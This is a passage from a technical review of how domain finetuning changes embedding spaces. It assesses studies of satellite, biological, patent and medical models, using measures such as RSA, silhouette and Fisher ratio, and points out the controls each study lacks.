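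A few early runs trained the whole model on the classification task instead of freezing the embeddings. In these runs, the original and adapted versions performed about equally well. The extra pretraining therefore helped simple classifiers trained on few labels, but full training could largely make up the difference.

### Comparing the space with expert judgement

Zhu, Duan and Li (2026), in *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?*, tested whether finetuning makes the relations between categories in a model's embedding space more like the relations experts see between them. They finetuned two sizes of Qwen3-Embedding, a text-only model, to identify which of 28 Reddit communities a post came from. Seventeen of the communities were about mental health and 11 were about other subjects, such as jokes or personal finance.

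For the expert view, they listed which symptoms belong to each community and measured how much the lists overlapped. They then averaged the embeddings of each community's posts and used RSA to compare the distances between these averages with the distances between the symptom lists.

| RSA with the symptom lists | Base model | Finetuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Mental-health communities, smaller model | 0.541 | 0.712 |
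| Mental-health communities, larger model | 0.628 | 0.763 |
| All communities, smaller model | 0.703 | 0.758 |
| All communities, larger model | 0.735 | 0.789 |

The results for the mental-health communities are more meaningful. The other communities have no symptoms on their lists, so separating mental health from everything else is enough to produce a high score.

This is better evidence than tighter clusters would be, because the training labels didn't describe symptoms. However, people in communities with similar symptoms also write about similar subjects. This makes their posts harder to tell apart, which could keep those communities close together even if the model learned nothing about symptoms.

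Zhu and colleagues tried to rule this out by controlling for emotional tone, writing style and topic, of which topic mattered most. With topic held constant, RSA was 0.42 before finetuning and 0.47 after in the smaller model, and 0.45 and 0.49 in the larger one. These values match the analysis of all 28 communities, where the separation between mental health and other subjects still contributes to RSA. Zhu and colleagues don't appear to have run the same test on the larger gains within mental health.

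The hospital could ask several pathologists to rate how closely its diagnoses are related, then compare the ratings with the distances between diagnoses in both models. It should do this separately for each organ. Otherwise, a model that only distinguishes lung from colon could score well.

### When behaviour changes but the embeddings don't

A model can learn something even if its embedding space doesn't change. If the hospital trains only a classifier on top of a frozen encoder, CKA is exactly 1, but the system may have gone from guessing to diagnosing accurately.

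The same can happen in a dual encoder when only the text vectors change. In the example with three coordinates, the base model classified every slide as healthy. Moving the tumour text to (0, 0.8, 0.6) and the healthy text to (0, 0.8, −0.6) lets the model classify every slide correctly without changing any image vector. The finetuned model has learned which word matches which existing visual feature.

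This mistake is easier to make with multimodal language models because researchers often freeze the image encoder. Zhang and colleagues froze both the encoder and the connector, so all five of their variants received identical image vectors, yet the variants' accuracy ranged from 57.1% to 71.7%. The differences appeared in the language model's hidden states, where a probe's accuracy at the answering position closely followed the model's own accuracy.

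If finetuning changes the answers but not the embeddings being compared, the hospital should repeat the comparison in later layers of the model. It should also check whether the model has learned about the disease or only how to word its answers. A model that used to reply "abnormal cells" and now replies "adenocarcinoma" may only have learned the hospital's vocabulary. Asking the original and finetuned models to choose from the same list of diagnoses, on slides from a new hospital, would help show which it has learned.

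## What comparisons in particular domains have found

Researchers have compared general and domain-adapted models on satellite images, living organisms, patents and medical data. Each study lacks at least one of the controls described so far, which often limits what we can conclude from it.

### Satellite images

The cleanest pair of models to compare is CLIP and RemoteCLIP, which is CLIP trained further on captioned satellite and aerial images. In *Satellite Pretraining Is Not One Thing*, Agrawal, Sathish and Nambiar (2026) confirmed that the two share an origin by showing that the weight matrices of their image encoders have an average cosine similarity of 0.999. They gave both models the same images with the same preprocessing. Two of the five datasets don't count towards their conclusion because RemoteCLIP's training data included those images.

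For the other three, they labelled 10% of the images. The nearest-neighbour classifier labels each test image based on its 20 nearest labelled images. The retrieval score is high when images of the same class come first in the ranking.

| Dataset, CLIP → RemoteCLIP | Nearest-neighbour accuracy | Linear probe accuracy | Retrieval score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatternNet, 38 kinds of scene | 95.5% → 97.1% | 98.5% → 98.8% | 73.4 → 83.7 |
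| EuroSAT, 10 types of land use | 81.4% → 88.0% | 93.5% → 94.9% | 43.8 → 54.9 |
| RESISC45, 45 kinds of scene | 85.4% → 90.3% | 91.3% → 93.0% | 51.0 → 67.1 |

All nine gains were statistically significant in at least five of six random splits of the data. On RESISC45, the silhouette by class rose from 0.13 to 0.23.

The measures that depend on distances improved much more than linear probe accuracy did. The gain in probe accuracy on RESISC45 also shrank from 4.5 points with 1% of the images labelled to 1.3 points with half labelled. RemoteCLIP's extra training therefore seems mostly to have made existing information easier to extract, although the remaining 1.3 points could be new information. The gains were largest for small man-made structures, such as tennis courts (13 points), while accuracy on wetlands fell by 2.7 points.

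This is good evidence that RemoteCLIP is better at telling scenes apart, including in datasets it hadn't seen. The comparison lacks one control, a copy of CLIP trained for just as long on captioned images of other subjects.

Training on satellite images doesn't guarantee such a gain. Agrawal and colleagues also compared versions of DINOv3, an image-only encoder, trained on web images and on satellite images. The satellite version had a silhouette of 0.03 on RESISC45, against 0.17 for the web version, and its linear probe was up to 22.5 points less accurate. Part of the deficit came from the choice of token. On one dataset, averaging the patch vectors raised the satellite version's nearest-neighbour accuracy from 43.2% to 60.5%, but the web version reached 85.9% with the same averaging.

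On four of the five datasets, the silhouette ranked the study's 14 encoders in almost the same order as nearest-neighbour accuracy did. The researchers note that this is expected, since both measures use the same cosine distances. The silhouette can therefore predict search quality without much compute, but it adds little independent evidence about what a model has learned.

These tests use only image vectors. *FarSLIP* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared smaller versions of CLIP and RemoteCLIP using text prompts. RemoteCLIP's average zero-shot accuracy over eight datasets was 46.2%, against 39.7% for CLIP, but more than half of the total gain came from a single dataset, and accuracy fell on three. RemoteCLIP was also worse at labelling individual pixels from text prompts, scoring 23.2 against 27.3 for CLIP. So although RemoteCLIP clusters images better, it evidently doesn't match images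 and texts better in every case.

In their finetuning experiments, Li and colleagues found that a model with a better cluster score can be a worse model. They used the Davies–Bouldin index, which compares the spread within categories with the distance between them. They finetuned CLIP to match objects in satellite images with their category names. One version used the patch vectors at the object's position in the full image, and another used the embedding of a crop of the object.

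| Model in Li and colleagues' runs | Cluster score against base | Zero-shot accuracy | Pixel labelling score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base CLIP | – | 50.6% | 34.5 |
| Finetuned on patch vectors | 21.8% better | 45.4% | 30.4 |
| Finetuned on crops | 18.3% better | 58.7% | 35.4 |

Of the two finetuned models, the one with the better clusters was worse than the base model. The researchers attribute this to a loss of "semantic coherence", meaning that the vectors for parts of an image with similar content became less similar. Semantic coherence fell by only 1.5% in the first version and rose by 1.2% in the second, so the explanation is plausible but not well established.

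### Living organisms

Gu, Stevens and colleagues (*BioCLIP 2*, 2025) made the BioCLIP 2 model by further training a CLIP model on 214 million images of organisms. Each image's text gives the organism's common name, scientific name and biological classification from kingdom to species. The researchers used a perceptual hash, which also catches near-copies, to remove test images from the training data.

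They then froze the original CLIP and BioCLIP 2 and tested both on questions that the training texts don't answer directly.

| Task | CLIP | BioCLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine facts about a fish's habitat and ecological role, all correct | 27.9% | 39.8% |
| Traits of animals absent from the classifier's training data (F1 score, 0 to 100) | 61.6 | 69.5 |
| Leaf diseases, one labelled example per class | 22.3% | 40.4% |
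| Grouping dried plants by species, including unlabelled species | 18.2% | 48.6% |

Gu and colleagues describe the knowledge of habitats and traits as an emergent property of training at this scale. The fish habitat result has a simpler explanation. Habitat is largely a property of the species, so a classifier can predict it by recognising the species, which BioCLIP 2 does much better. Testing the habitat classifier only on families of fish absent from its training data would make this shortcut harder. The test on animal traits comes closer to this, since it uses five animals absent from the classifier's training data, though they may resemble relatives that were included.

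The researchers attribute the result to the biological classification in the texts, because related species tend to live in similar ways. Their experiment suggests that the higher ranks account for only a small part of it. In a version trained on about 10 million images, using only scientific names, which still include the genus, lowered the fish score by 1.3 points, while models trained on that dataset were about seven points ahead of CLIP.

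The same problem affects their most striking picture, a t-SNE map that arranges Darwin's finches from small beaks to large ones. Warbler finches, tree finches and ground finches mostly belong to different genera, and the training texts name the genus, so the map may simply reflect that. A better test would compare beak measurements within one genus with distances in the full embedding space.

The results within species are harder to explain away, because the classification doesn't distinguish males from females or young animals from adults. Gu and colleagues measured how much of these differences lies along the directions that separate species:

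$$\rho=\frac{\lVert U^{\top}D\rVert_F^2}{\lVert D\rVert_F^2}$$

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the species averages, and each column of D is one difference, such as male minus female. Suppose species differ only in the first two coordinates and a male-female difference is (0.1, 0, 0.3). The squared length of that difference is 0.10, of which 0.01 lies in the first two coordinates, so ρ is 0.01/0.10, or 0.1.

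The share ρ fell as the amount of training data grew, so sex and age became less entangled with species. The baseline for judging a low value is the ρ expected of a random direction, which in a 768-dimensional space is m/768 for m species, or about 0.11 for the 81 bird species in the data on sex. A value near that baseline means that differences in sex are unrelated to differences between species, which can happen without the model having dedicated directions for sex.

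They also computed the Fisher ratio, which divides the squared distance between two group averages by the spread within the groups:

$$\text{FDR}=\frac{\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}$$

With more training data, BioCLIP 2's average vectors for males and females moved closer together, but the spread within each sex shrank even more, so the ratio of distance to spread rose. Classifiers trained on the vectors became better at telling the sexes apart, even though the distance between the averages alone would have suggested that the model was losing the distinction.

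Gu and colleagues offer a proof that the contrastive loss barely penalises variation within a species if it is perpendicular to the differences between species. As they acknowledge, this explains how such variation can survive training, but not why it becomes easier to separate. With 952,000 labels and 768 dimensions, probably no direction is perpendicular to every difference between species. The argument can therefore apply only approximately, to species the model might confuse with one another.

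BioCLIP 2 provides the broadest evidence of domain learning among these cases. It separates categories better and handles several new tasks. There is weaker evidence that its embeddings capture ecological relationships between species, because these are hard to distinguish from kinship.

To limit forgetting, the researchers mixed 26 million ordinary image-text pairs into the training. *Infusing fine-grained visual knowledge to Vision-Language Models* (Ypsilantis, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows why this matters. They finetuned SigLIP's image encoder on product photographs, and its ability to find similar food photographs dropped rapidly. Penalising changes to the weights prevented this only when the penalty was so strong that the model hardly learned. Penalising changes to the embeddings of general photographs also prevented it, though product search was somewhat worse than without the penalty.

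### Patent drawings

Consoloni, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the limits of visual-language models in engineering knowledge representation*, finetuned CLIP on US patents granted between 2020 and 2024. They paired the drawing on each patent's front page with its first claim, which sets out the invention's main features. The dataset contains 1,383,944 pairs, though they describe it as 1.5 million, and they used 1,107,155 of them for training.

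The test was to find the earlier patents that examiners had cited. The queries were 232 patents for helmets, breathing masks and electric motors or generators, and the candidates were 1,035 cited patents. The table gives the share of the top five results that were correct.

| Search method | Base CLIP | Finetuned |
|---|---|---|
| Claim as query, drawings as candidates | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Drawing as query, claims as candidates | 2.4% | 3.3% |
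| Sum of the claim and drawing vectors on both sides | 7.8% | 8.5% |

With the summed vectors, the first result was correct for 29 of the 232 queries before finetuning and 35 after. A difference of six queries could easily be due to chance, and the study gives no uncertainty ranges.

The cross-modal scores are very low. Picking candidates at random from the same one of three fields as the patent would be correct about 1.3% of the time. Searching drawings with a claim is correct less than twice as often.

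The sum does better, but this may have little to do with combining two kinds of information. If x and t are the drawing and claim vectors of one patent, and x′ and t′ those of another, then

$$(x+t)\cdot(x'+t')=x\cdot x'+t\cdot t'+x\cdot t'+t\cdot x'$$

The first two terms compare drawings with drawings and claims with claims. A text-only search using the claims might work as well, but Consoloni and colleagues didn't test one.

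They also measured what share of the top 30 results came from the same field as the query. For helmets it was 92%, and they conclude from this that the finetuned model has learned enough general engineering knowledge to classify patents. However, helmets make up 64% of the candidates, and they report no corresponding figure for the base model, CLIP, which could probably distinguish a helmet from a motor before finetuning.

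The failure on fine technical detail is real, but its cause is unclear. CLIP's text encoder accepts only 77 tokens and the average claim has 243, so the model never receives about 70% of the text, which may include the details it misses. Another possible cause is that the training task differs from the test. The contrastive loss rewards matching a drawing with its own claim, whereas an examiner cites a different invention because it is technically relevant. Recall on the 138,395 held-out pairs would show whether finetuning at least improved the matching of drawings with their own claims, but the study doesn't report it.

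There is almost no evidence here that finetuning taught CLIP to relate inventions as an examiner would, and no direct evidence about whether finetuning improved its matching of drawings with texts. Consoloni and colleagues also conclude that dataset quality matters more than size, but they varied neither quality nor size, so this remains a guess.

### Medical images and pathology reports

In medicine, Restrepo, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings*, compared two general dual encoders, CLIP and SigLIP, with two medical ones, BioMedCLIP and MedSigLIP. All four embedded the same four medical and four general datasets. One of the measures was the length of the average vector:

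$$R=\left\lVert\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}v_i\right\rVert$$

For vectors of length 1, R² equals the average cosine over all pairs of inputs, including each input paired with itself. Squaring the published R values therefore gives a measure of how closely the image embeddings cluster.

| Average cosine between images | SigLIP | MedSigLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Skin lesions | 0.87 | 0.74 |
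| Retinas, first dataset | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| Retinas, portable camera | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| General images, average of four datasets | 0.56 | 0.48 |

The medical images are much less crowded in MedSigLIP than in SigLIP, and the difference is about four times as large as for the general images. In the chemistry model, too, domain passages spread out more than control passages. However, skin lesion images are slightly more crowded in BioMedCLIP than in CLIP, and the accompanying texts are far more crowded in MedSigLIP than in SigLIP (0.94 against 0.65).

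The main weakness is that these are separately released models, not one model before and after finetuning. They may differ in size, training data and training method, and any of these could affect the spread.

Restrepo and colleagues then moved the image and text vectors towards each other, rescaled them to length 1, and trained a linear classifier on both together. Partly closing the gap usually improved the predictions, but closing it completely sometimes made them slightly worse, especially for the medical models on retinal images. The researchers suggest that the vectors then lose some of the information specific to images or to text.

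A shift alone can't have this effect on a linear classifier, because it adds the same vector to every image's embedding and the classifier can cancel that by changing its constant term. The improvement must come from the rescaling or the way the classifier trained. Moving the vectors towards the middle makes them shorter, so scaling them back to length 1 enlarges the differences between inputs. With a small learning rate and early stopping, larger differences could help the classifier learn more before training ended. Standardising the vectors and training until the loss stops falling would test this explanation.

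*Diagnosing Transformers* (Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2023), an older, text-only study, measured five versions of BERT before and after finetuning on 2,907 prostate cancer pathology reports. These reports had labels, unlike those in the FinBERT study. One of the four tasks was to read off the primary Gleason grade, which describes how abnormal the most common tumour pattern looks. Only 3% of the reports had grade 5.

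Before finetuning, PubMedBERT, a model trained only on medical abstracts, had the best average score across the four tasks when tested with linear probes. After finetuning, it scored 0.770 out of 1 on the primary grade, while Clinical BioBERT, which was trained on general text, medical papers and hospital notes, scored 0.959. Hsu and colleagues conclude that finetuning distorted PubMedBERT's features and made them less suitable.

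The first half of this comparison is weak because PubMedBERT's probe score (0.494) was barely higher than ordinary BERT's (0.493) and Clinical BioBERT's (0.487). The finetuned PubMedBERT did about as well as the other models on the other three tasks. Where it failed, it seems to have overfitted the rare grade. The researchers saw a similar failure on a second medical dataset when they made one class rare, but not when the classes were balanced.

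The embedding geometry was only a partial warning sign for PubMedBERT. RSA between each model and its finetuned version showed a moderate change in PubMedBERT, similar to the change in BioBERT, which scored 0.933 on the primary grade. The clusters were more informative, but only on the test reports, where PubMedBERT mixed the grades that it had separated in the training reports.

Clusters also helped find bad data, a use that doesn't require any claim about what the model understands. A urologist reviewed training reports that lay outside every cluster and found wrong labels, contradictions and missing information among them.

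### The cases side by side

The last column gives the explanation that each study's own controls leave most open.

| Domain | Measure | Change | Behavioural check | Strongest remaining rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite scenes | Silhouette by class | 0.13 → 0.23 | Better classification and image search on unseen datasets | Further training on any captioned images might help too |
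| Satellite objects, patch-vector version | Davies–Bouldin index | 21.8% better | Zero-shot accuracy fell by 5.2 points | The loss tightened the categories without improving the model |
| Species and their ecology | t-SNE maps by habitat and beak size | Clearer groups | Habitat and role score rose from 27.9% to 39.8% | The model recognises species and their relatives |
| Sex and age within species | Fisher ratio; overlap with species directions | Ratio rose, overlap fell | Classifiers separated the groups better | Photographs may differ by sex or age in setting or pose |
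| Patents | Share of top 30 results from the same field | 92% for helmets after finetuning; no base figure | Citation search hardly improved | CLIP could already tell the fields apart |
| Medical images | Average cosine between chest X-rays | 0.95 in SigLIP, 0.54 in MedSigLIP | Narrowing the modality gap usually helped a linear classifier | The models differ in more than medical training |
| Pathology reports, text only | RSA and clusters | Moderate change in PubMedBERT; grades mixed in test reports | 0.770 on the primary Gleason grade, against 0.959 for Clinical BioBERT | Too few examples of the rare grade |
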